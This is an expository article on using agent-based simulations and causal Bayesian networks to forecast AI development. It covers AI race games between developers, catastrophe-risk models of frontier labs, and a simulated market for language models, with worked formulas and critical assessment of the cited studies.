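# Agent-based simulation and causal networks in forecasting AI development

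## What are agent-based models and causal networks?

Agent-based models and causal networks are two methods for working out how a complicated process may unfold when nobody can run it as an experiment. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which individual actors follow rules and their interactions produce the overall outcome. A causal network is a diagram of events, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each event. Epidemiologists use agent-based models to test lockdowns, and doctors use causal networks for diagnosis. More recently, researchers have used both to study the future of AI, for instance whether competing companies will cut corners on safety, or how likely a given chain of events is to end in disaster.

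### What an AI forecast can be about

The most familiar AI forecasts give a date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of a standing panel, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the useful desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

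The same panel also forecast the longest software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the best AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answers were between three and four hours. A model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

A forecast can also be about which company or country has the strongest AI systems, and by what margin. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* includes related questions on the valuations and hiring of technology companies. Forecasts of adoption cover how many people and firms use AI, and for what. Other forecasts are about harm. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the same institute, covers losses from cybercrime and the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

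These subjects are easy to confuse. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguish between when a capability first exists, when products widely include it, and when it measurably changes society. The gaps can be long. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

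Much of the modelling work aims at transformative AI, which means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 in a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His rough definition was AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed version gave three alternative ways to qualify:

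- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing the technology behind such a transition
- AI that could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the work behind most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in the world as it stood in 2016
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives such a transition

None of this requires a humanlike mind. A system that speeds up a few important sciences and is hopeless at everything else could count.

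"Transformative AI" sets a higher bar than readers tend to realize. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that people confused it with a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions of the term and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They proposed three levels of transformation instead: a lasting change to one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war; a technology that spreads through the whole economy, as electricity did; and a new industrial revolution. The ambiguity matters to anyone building a model because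 two experts who give different probabilities for "transformative AI by 2040" may have different events in mind.

### The parts of an agent-based model

The actors in an agent-based model can be people, companies, governments or anything else that makes decisions. Each actor has a state, which is the information the model tracks about it, and decision rules, which determine what it does next based on its state and what it can observe. The actors operate in an environment, such as a market, a legal regime or a map, and time moves forward in steps. *Model Choice for Quantitative Health Impact Assessment and Modelling*, a review of methods in public health, groups these elements under properties, actions, rules, time and environment.

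A small epidemic model makes it concrete. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, place one person on each cell of a square grid. Each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. At every time step, a susceptible person catches the disease with probability

1 − (1 − α)^k

where k is the number of infected people in the adjacent cells and α is the chance that any one of them passes the disease on. If α is 0.2, one infected neighbour gives a 20% chance of infection and two give 36%. Infected people recover with some fixed probability per step, and recovered people lose their immunity with another. To decide each case, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and checks whether it falls below the relevant probability. Everyone's state updates at once and the next step begins.

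Whether an outbreak occurs, and how far it spreads, depends on who happens to stand next to whom and on the random draws, because no rule specifies an outbreak directly. The same model produces a different history with fresh random numbers, so you can learn very little from a single run. Modellers therefore run the simulation hundreds or thousands of times and look at the distribution of results. If 230 of 1,000 runs end with most of the grid infected, the model's probability of that outcome is 23%, give or take a percentage point or so of sampling noise. More runs reduce this noise but don't correct a wrong rule.

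In a model of AI development, the actors can be developers instead of people. A developer's state might include its capability level, its cash and its spending on safety. A rule might be as simple as "if a rival is ahead, halve the time spent on testing", or it might let the developer learn from experience. The environment could include customers and a regulator, a time step could be three months, and a random draw could determine whether a research project succeeds. In a newer variant, a large language model replaces the fixed rule and makes the actor's decisions. Researchers call such an actor a generative agent.

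The hard part is choosing parameters like α. Calibration means choosing them so that the model's output matches known data. Validation means testing whether the model represents the real system well enough for its intended use. A calibrated model can still fail validation, because quite different sets of rules can reproduce the same past data.

### The parts of a Bayesian network

A causal network is a special case of a Bayesian network, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised as a language for reasoning with probabilities. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that never lead from a variable back to itself. Each variable has probabilities that depend only on the variables pointing to it, which are called its "parents". A causal network treats a variable's parents as its direct causes, which Bayesian networks in general need not do.

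Take three yes-or-no variables:

- Investment: spending on AI stays high until 2035.
- Adoption: most large firms depend on AI by 2035.
- Transformation: transformative AI arrives by 2040.

Draw one arrow from Investment to Adoption and another from Investment to Transformation. Each variable now needs a probability table, the list of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. Investment has no direct causes, so it needs only one number, say 0.6. The others need two each. (All the numbers are invented.)

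| Probability of "yes" | If investment stays high | If investment falls |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Transformation | 0.5 | 0.1 |

These five numbers fix the probability of every possible combination of events, through the product rule for networks. The joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | direct causes of Xₙ)

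The vertical bar means "given". In the example, the probability that all three events happen is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21.

With three yes-or-no variables, the network needs five numbers instead of seven, a modest saving that grows quickly as variables are added. Twenty such variables have more than a million combinations, but if none has more than three direct causes, the network needs at most 160 numbers. This makes it feasible to fill in a network by expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. The process can still be laborious, because every extra direct cause doubles the size of a yes-or-no variable's table. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among the method's main weaknesses, along with the amount of computation large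 networks require.

Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities needed, but each missing arrow is a claim about the world. The example has no arrow between Adoption and Transformation, which implies that if we already know what happened to investment, learning about adoption should not change our forecast of transformative AI. This is easy to dispute, because firms that adopt AI pay for it, and their money funds more research. Adding that path would create a loop from investment to adoption and back to investment, and causal networks by definition have no loops. The usual solution is to split the variables by date, so that investment in 2028 affects adoption in 2030, which affects investment in 2032, but this makes the network much larger.

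### When an arrow means a cause

So far the arrows have only organised probabilities, which is not enough to show what causes what. The example can be redrawn as a chain, from Adoption to Investment to Transformation. With suitable probability tables, the chain gives every combination of events exactly the same probability as the original network, so no one could tell the two diagrams apart by observation alone, however much data they had on these three variables.

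The two networks give different predictions when someone intervenes. In both, the probability of transformative AI by 2040 starts at 34% and rises to 41% on the news that most large firms depend on AI, since widespread adoption is a sign of high investment. If governments force firms to adopt AI, the probability stays at 34% in the original network, because forced adoption is not evidence of investment. In the chain, it rises to 41% because adoption increases investment. A minister deciding on a subsidy needs to know which network is right, and cannot work that out from the probabilities alone.

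An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, whereas an observation only finds that it has that value. On the diagram, intervening on X means deleting every arrow into X and fixing its value, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A causal network is a Bayesian network whose arrows can be used in this way to work out the effects of interventions. The modeller must therefore also assume that each remaining table stays the same when someone intervenes elsewhere in the network, and that the diagram includes every important common cause of any two variables. Support for these assumptions has to come from experiments, which are scarce for questions about AI in 2040, or from knowledge of how things work.

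A structural causal model also specifies the mechanism behind each variable, as an equation that computes the variable from its direct causes and a random term. For example, the equation for Transformation could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and return "yes" if the number is below 0.5 when investment is high, or below 0.1 when investment is low. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x.

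That equation has the same form as a rule in the epidemic model. Dyer and colleagues rewrite their simulation as a structural causal model, in which each person's state at the next step depends on their current state, their neighbours' states and a random number. A lockdown becomes an intervention that sets α to zero for a period. Each time step has its own variables, so the arrows only run forward in time and can't form a loop. In principle, then, an agent-based model can also be a causal model, though an enormous one with a variable for every actor at every time step.

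### Rules of behaviour or probabilities of events

A modeller building an agent-based model specifies rules of behaviour and gets the probabilities of events as output. For a causal network, the modeller has to list the events and supply their probabilities in order to calculate their combined consequence.

Someone who doubts a simulation of competing developers, such as a race game (a repeated game in which developers choose in each round between slower safe work and faster unsafe work), will dispute one of its rules, for example that a company that has fallen behind will skip its tests. Someone who doubts a causal network like that of the MTAIR project, which maps routes to transformative AI and its risks, will dispute a number or a missing arrow. A simulation's rules can produce outcomes that its author neither specified nor expected, whereas a network contains only the events its author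 included. But a modeller can add new evidence, or an expert's opinion about one event, to a network almost at once. An agent-based model has no obvious place for the opinion that a treaty has a 30% chance of passing, unless the modeller makes its passage a random draw and stops simulating the governments concerned.

Aggregate models, a third family, use equations to link totals such as compute or research output, and they do not simulate a population of interacting actors. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how AI could speed up AI research, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, is one example.

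### How forecasters rated the methods in 2020

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports the only attempt to have specialists rank methods for forecasting AI. It used a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which participants see a summary of the group's answers before they respond again. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part. In the first round, they named the questions and methods that researchers should prioritise. In the second, 12 of them rated these for importance and feasibility on a scale from 1 to 5. They could skip items, and most skipped many.

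| Method | Importance | Feasibility | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3.59 | 3.50 | 8 |
| Bayesian methods | 3.88 | 4.05 | 6 |
| Hybrids of statistics and judgment | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 for importance, 5 for feasibility |
| Average over all methods | 3.64 | 3.88 | |

An appendix to the paper gives simulation a score of 3.7 for feasibility. Hybrids ranked highest of all the methods for importance. Simulation scored slightly below average on both importance and feasibility, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute to a lack of data. Climate scientists have the measurements to build a model of the world, but AI forecasters do not. This is a reasonable guess, but the raters did not give it as a reason.

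Each method had only six or eight raters, so these scores are weak evidence. The gap in importance between simulation and Bayesian methods is 0.29 of a point, less than the standard error of either score. Hybrids lead simulation by nearly a full point, which is more substantial but still comes from only a few raters.

The categories are also broader than the two methods compared here, and nobody in the study rated agent-based models or causal networks by name. "Simulation" includes much more than agent-based models. "Bayesian methods" covers any statistical method that updates probabilities on evidence, and most of these don't use a network or model causes. A causal network that combines data with expert opinion could equally count as a hybrid.

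Later work has not filled the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a far larger Delphi study, asked 272 experts to estimate the severity of harms from AI but did not compare forecasting methods. The 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues concentrates on expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. It names agent-based modelling as a possible complement to these methods, in a sentence that also mentions science fiction.

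## How does an agent-based model simulate a race between AI developers?

A common worry about AI is that developers will skip safety work for fear of losing to a rival who skips it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this worry as a race game simple enough that a few lines of algebra give its main results. Later researchers have put the same game on networks, where algebra is no longer enough and they use simulation instead. Economists have studied similar races in which developers plan ahead instead of imitating each other.

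### The rules of the race

Two developers compete to be the first to dominate some field of AI, which takes W steps. In each round, a developer works either safely, which completes one step, or unsafely, which completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, a developer that always works safely needs 100 rounds, and one that always works unsafely needs about 67.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main examples |
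|---|---|---|
| W | Steps needed to finish | 100 (short race) or 1,000,000 (long race) |
| b | Income the market pays out each round | 4 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| c | Cost of working safely for one round | 1 |
| s | Speed of unsafe work, if safe work has speed 1 | 1.5 |
| p_r | Probability that a setback ruins a developer who is always unsafe | Varies from 0 to 1 |
| p_fo | Probability per round that someone detects unsafe work | Varies from 0 to 1 |

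The developers split each round's income, b, in proportion to their speed. With the values in the table, and if nobody checks for unsafe work, two safe developers earn 1 each per round (half of 4, minus the safety cost). If one is unsafe and the other safe, the unsafe developer earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each. So unsafe work pays better in any single round, whatever the rival does.

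Unsafe development carries two risks. The first is detection, which leaves the developer with nothing that round and gives a safe rival the whole market. When the chance of detection, p_fo, is 0.5, a safe developer facing an unsafe one averages 1.8 per round and its rival averages 1.2. The larger risk is a setback, which wipes out everything an unsafe developer has earned, including the prize. The probability of a setback is p_r for a developer who is unsafe in every round and half that for one who is unsafe half the time. In the basic version of the game, a setback hurts only the developer who took the risk.

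Whoever completes all W steps first takes B, and developers who finish together share it.

Han and colleagues allow developers three strategies. Some always work safely, some never do, and conditionally safe developers start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

### How the population learns

The model has a population of Z developers, usually 100, each with one of the three strategies. They race each other in pairs, and a developer's success is its average payoff per round. From time to time, developer A compares its payoff f_A with the payoff f_B of another developer, B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

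1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

The parameter β controls how much payoffs matter. If β is 0, A copies the other developer with probability 50%, whatever each of them earns. If β is 0.1, the value in most of the examples, A copies someone who earns the same with probability 50%, and someone who earns 10 more per round with probability 73%. Occasionally a developer switches to a random strategy. These rules are assumptions about how decision-makers behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines whether human players behave this way, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) examines whether language models do.

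Han and colleagues assume that random switches are very rare. A newcomer's strategy then either spreads to everybody or dies out before the next newcomer appears, so the whole population uses the same strategy almost all the time. This lets them calculate the result without running the simulation. They first calculate each strategy's chance of spreading from one newcomer to the whole population, which is 1 in 100 if payoffs make no difference. From these chances they work out the fraction of time the population spends in each of its three uniform states.

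Developers change their strategies only between races, after seeing how the others did. This describes an industry in which many companies launch many products reasonably well. It describes a single race to AGI among a handful of companies much less well, because there is no later race in which to copy the winner's strategy.

### Two thresholds in a short race

A race is short, in the sense of the model, when the prize per step B/W is far larger than the round income b. In the example B/W is 100 and b is 4, so the income, the safety cost and the detection of unsafe work hardly matter. What remains is the prize. These are the approximate payoffs per round:

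| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/(2W) = 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p_r)sB/W = 150(1 − p_r) | (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) = 75(1 − p_r) |

The factor s appears because an unsafe developer finishes in fewer rounds and so earns more per round.

Suppose first that everyone behaves alike. Safety is better for all of them if

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)sB/(2W)

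which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s. This is the welfare threshold.

Imitation has a threshold of its own. A lone safe newcomer is more likely to take over an unsafe population than the reverse if safe developers earn more when the population is split evenly between the two strategies. (This holds exactly only for large populations.) In an even split, each developer meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often, so the condition is

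B/(2W) + 0 > (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/(2W))

The right-hand side equals (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), and the condition simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, while a safe developer never wins more than half.

For s = 1.5 the welfare threshold is 0.33 and the imitation threshold is 0.78. They divide the possible levels of risk into three zones:

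- Below 0.33 is the innovation zone. Developers earn more if all of them are unsafe, and imitation takes them there. Enforcing safety would lower their earnings.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78 is the dilemma zone. Developers would earn more if all of them were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. Here regulation helps.
- Above 0.78 is the compliance zone. Setbacks are so likely that imitation already favours safety, and regulation changes little.

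At a risk of 0.6, each developer earns 50 per round if everyone is safe and 30 if everyone is unsafe. But a single unsafe developer among safe ones earns 60, so others copy it until everyone is unsafe and earns 30.

Conditional safety does not prevent this, because a conditionally safe developer retaliates only from the second round on, and by then its rival has a lead that the safe developer never closes. Letting setbacks hurt the safe rival as well does not change either threshold, since a safe developer who meets an unsafe one has almost nothing to lose.

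Adding developers to each race raises the imitation threshold but leaves the welfare threshold unchanged. With N developers, the imitation threshold is 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. A larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer, and one is enough to take the prize from everyone else.

| Speed of unsafe work (s) | Welfare threshold | Imitation threshold, 2 developers | Imitation threshold, 5 developers |
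|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The dilemma zone is widest in the top row, where cutting corners saves the least time. This follows from the rule about the prize, under which a developer who is 10% faster wins just as surely as one who is three times as fast. A tiny advantage is therefore enough to tempt every developer into a risk that gains them almost nothing as a group. The zone would be narrower if customers split their business between two products that arrived a month apart.

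Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the developers. Users and bystanders have no payoffs, even in the version with shared setbacks, where an accident also hurts rival developers. An accident that harmed a million people would count only as lost revenue for developers. Including the harm to outsiders would lower the welfare threshold and turn part of the innovation zone into a dilemma zone, so the model is not evidence that a 30% risk of an AI disaster is acceptable.

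### The long race

When W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step and the developers live off their round income. Speed then drops out of the welfare threshold, which becomes

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²))

With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, this is 0.5. Safe and conditionally safe developers do much better than in a short race, because retaliation now reduces an unsafe rival's income over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

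Han and colleagues find that, without detection, imitation favours conditional safety over constant unsafe work once p_r exceeds 0.25, although developers would earn more as a group by working unsafely until p_r reaches 0.5. In this dilemma zone, between 0.25 and 0.5, the population is too cautious, so the researchers recommend encouraging risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

This part of the result is fragile because the payoff table assigns no risk of a setback to a conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe rival, even though that developer acts unsafely in every round after the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and the zone would disappear. The recommendation is better supported where detection is common. When p_fo is 0.5, always-safe developers win at any level of risk, although the group would earn more from unsafe work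 if p_r is below 0.33. But this is close to saying that penalties deter people from doing something the model assumes is harmless to outsiders.

### Developers with unequal influence

The formulas above hold only if every developer is equally likely to meet every other. A model with only two players can include some inequality between them and still be solved with algebra. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for instance, models a frontrunner whose chance of winning depends on the size of its lead and on how uncertain the technology is. A model of a thousand developers who each have different rivals is much harder to solve this way, so simulation is more useful there.

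*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the race on four kinds of network, using only the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies. Linked developers compete and can copy each other. In the simplest network, 100 developers are all linked to each other. In the next, 1,024 developers sit on a square grid with four neighbours each. The other two are scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, in which the average developer has four links but a few hubs have far more. One of these also contains many triangles, so two rivals of the same developer are often rivals of each other.

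At each step, every developer races all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. One developer, chosen at random, then compares its total with that of a random neighbour and may copy that neighbour, by the same formula as before but with β set to 1. On the scale-free networks, the simulation runs for 10,000 generations, each with as many opportunities to copy as there are developers. Every data point is an average over 25 runs on each of 10 networks.

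The grid made almost no difference. The scale-free networks reduced unsafe work in the short race at nearly every level of risk and speed, most of all in the network with many triangles. The dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. In the long race, these networks mostly made developers more willing to take risks where that benefited the group, and sometimes where it did not.

The payoffs suggest why hubs help in a short race. Suppose p_r is 0.5 and a hub has 40 rivals. If the hub is unsafe and its rivals are safe, it earns 75 from each race, or 3,000 in total. But this success leads its rivals to copy it, which cuts its total to 1,500. A safe hub's success lasts, because it earns 2,000 when its rivals copy it.

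Scale-free networks help only if developers with more rivals are also richer. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total payoff by its number of links, these networks behaved much like the grid. The benefit therefore comes more from unequal wealth, and from others copying the wealthy, than from the network's shape.

They also tested a policy of making the best-connected developers permanently safe. In the dilemma zone of the short race, unsafe work among the other developers fell sharply as the hubs were made safe, then levelled off. Where every developer was linked to every other, making 10% of them permanently safe had very little effect. In the long race, one permanently safe developer at the largest hub was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even when the group would have gained from more risk.

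The simulated companies differ only in how many rivals they have, and all work at the same speed and run the same risks, so the result does not show whether a regulator should start with the biggest companies. The leading AI labs are few and all compete with each other, so they look more like the fully linked network, where the policy did little. The result may be more useful for the thousands of firms that build products on the leading models.

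### Labs that plan ahead

In most economic models of an AI race, the labs know the rules, anticipate how their rivals will respond and choose whatever is best for themselves. The modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can do better by changing only its own choice. These models include no population of agents and no copying of strategies, and they usually don't involve simulation.

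This changes the answer even with the short-race payoffs above. Suppose two labs each calculate their best option and choose once between always safe and always unsafe. If its rival is unsafe, a lab does best to be unsafe too, unless a setback is almost certain, because a safe lab would lose the prize anyway. If its rival is safe, a lab does best to be safe once p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 when s is 1.5. Above that level there are two equilibria, one with both labs safe and one with both unsafe, and the theory does not determine which the labs will reach. Imitation does select one, and at a risk of 0.7 it selects the unsafe one.

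Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar overlap in a richer model. Two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single disaster rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

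- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot keep pace with safety research for good.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The distance between them is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the damage that one firm's progress does to the other.

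A firm in this model may slow down because it expects its rival to do the same and expects a race if it cheats. Conditionally safe developers in the race game make the same threat, but in a short race the threat comes too late to matter. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide their newest systems until release. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may then continue only if the delay before release is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

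*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Imitating developers could also end up in such a race, but only by copying whoever had done well before, without foreseeing the harm as these firms do.

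### A race with numbers attached

Most of these models use numbers chosen for convenience, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to use realistic ones. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race takes place during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If no catastrophe occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning it.

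There are no data on this period to calibrate the model against, so Gan takes four figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, three companies lead the field, and a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. That probability would fall to about 40% if the government capped each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. He then adjusts how strongly a head start affects the odds until 50% is the labs' best choice. With the fitted value, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

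A lab will accept another month of delay only if the extra safety research reduces danger by enough. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly disaster rates added together. The required reduction is

N × r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the contest and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% per month of delay. If one rule bound all the labs together, the required reduction would be r alone, or 0.25%. No lab would lose its place by waiting, and the labs would count the whole danger instead of a third each.

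| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
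| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

How much the contest for first place contributes to the risk depends on what Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. If each lab first has to count the full danger of its own research, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, but it drops to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

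Much of this result follows from the model's assumptions. Gan assumes that labs race hard despite a 75% risk, finds that impatience and shared danger explain only a small part of this, and attributes the rest to the contest, as he acknowledges. A simpler explanation is that labs think the risk is far below 75%. In the model, if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even with no prize for coming first. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, for which the figure should be higher, but lab leaders may well hold similar views.

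The finding that more labs raise the risk is more robust. Going from two labs to three raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, and a fourth raises it to 81%. These figures assume that the total danger for a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every new lab brings its own danger, each lab may do less research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. Han and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion with different assumptions about behaviour. But all three assume a large reward for arriving early, so they would all be wrong if that assumption is false.

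A more surprising result is that open source would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also move everyone closer to the danger, so each would have to take the full danger into account. Gan stresses that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too. The model also leaves out misuse, such as terrorists using open models, because its catastrophe is the labs themselves losing control of AI.

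The risk falls much less if only one lab slows down. If one of the three slows to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the labs have as much reason to race as before.

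### Why these models do not give dates

In the race game, Han and colleagues choose the length of the race, W, and a round has no fixed duration. The 10,000 generations in the network simulations count opportunities to copy a neighbour, not months or years. Gan's model does run in months, but the 18 months come from the scenario, and the model does not supply the start date. Someone with a forecast of that date could use the model to estimate how much a common rule would delay the end of the takeoff. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two competing countries will build AGI, so it cannot be used to forecast whether AGI will be built.

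The probability of a disaster also has to come from outside the model. A threshold of 0.78 indicates how imitating developers would behave at each level of risk, but not how high the risk actually is. A causal network of the same race would need this probability too.

A model that predicted dates would also have to let the developers' behaviour change the length of the race. In the race game, that length, W, stays the same however much the developers neglect safety, which Han and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. If the public loses trust in AI after a string of unsafe products, for example, the race may become longer.

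## How are AI markets, adoption and government decisions simulated?

In the race game, developers split a fixed income each round, there are no customers, and the only element resembling a government is the chance that someone detects unsafe work. Other simulations start with AI systems already on sale and follow the firms that buy them, the workers who have to adapt to them and the governments that regulate them. A language model makes the agents' decisions in some of the newest simulations, while others are tabletop exercises with human players.

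### A market for language models

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, simulate competition among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek. Each company's main decision is how exclusive to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that lets anyone download its model is near 0, and one that keeps its model behind a paywall is near 1. OpenAI starts at 0.70 and DeepSeek at 0.20. Exclusivity brings in money now but later reduces the company's users, borrowed ideas and reputation. Each company raises its exclusivity until the extra income no longer covers the future loss.

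The customers are 2,000 users. User i gives company j the score

U_ij = αT_j + βP_j + γS_j + δN_j + ε_ij

where T, P, S and N measure how attractive the company is on technology, price, safety and network effects (the advantage of using what many others use), and ε is a random element of taste. The users come in six equally common types, such as technical experts and bargain hunters, who weight these things differently. They also get a bonus for staying with a familiar brand and pay a cost for switching. The scores become choices through the same curve that governs imitation in the race game. If there were only two companies and one scored a full point higher before the random element, 73% of users would choose it.

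A government agent sets the rules of the market to maximize total welfare. Welfare combines the benefits to users and companies with the value of innovation, minus the harm to outsiders. Zhang and Zhang compare five policies, simulating each one 100 times with 20 steps per run.

| Policy | Average welfare score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40,005 | |
| Subsidies for open models | 41,016 | +2.5% |
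| Tax on harm to others | 44,461 | +11.1% |
| 35% cap on market share | 40,559 | +1.4% |
| Combined package | 45,275 | +13.2% |

Zhang and Zhang conclude that governments need a package of policies. But the tax alone achieves 85% of the package's gain, so the table supports using only the tax at least as well.

The cap did very little, probably because companies rarely grew big enough for it to affect them. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. With six companies, this index is at least 0.207 if one of them holds 35% of the market. Without any intervention, it averaged 0.190 and was 0.204 or less in about 95 of the 100 runs, so in nearly every run no company held 35% at the time of measurement. Zhang and Zhang nevertheless describe the cap as a strong constraint on OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

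### What a stylized calibration allows

Zhang and Zhang set their parameters by "stylized calibration", which is looser than ordinary calibration because the parameters only have to match the facts in direction and relative size. In the model, for example, Google starts with more capital than DeepSeek, and Anthropic invests the most in safety. The starting market shares are 2024 estimates, and the 35% cap is taken from a common legal threshold for market dominance. Zhang and Zhang say that they based the users' preferences on surveys and market research, but they cite none.

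They did not check whether the simulated market could reproduce any period of the real market's history. The closest they come to such a check is scoring three OpenAI models on an index of openness and public benefit. The score falls from 0.86 for GPT-2 to 0.37 for GPT-4, as their theory predicts for a company whose position is getting stronger. But this exercise covers only one company and did not use the simulation.

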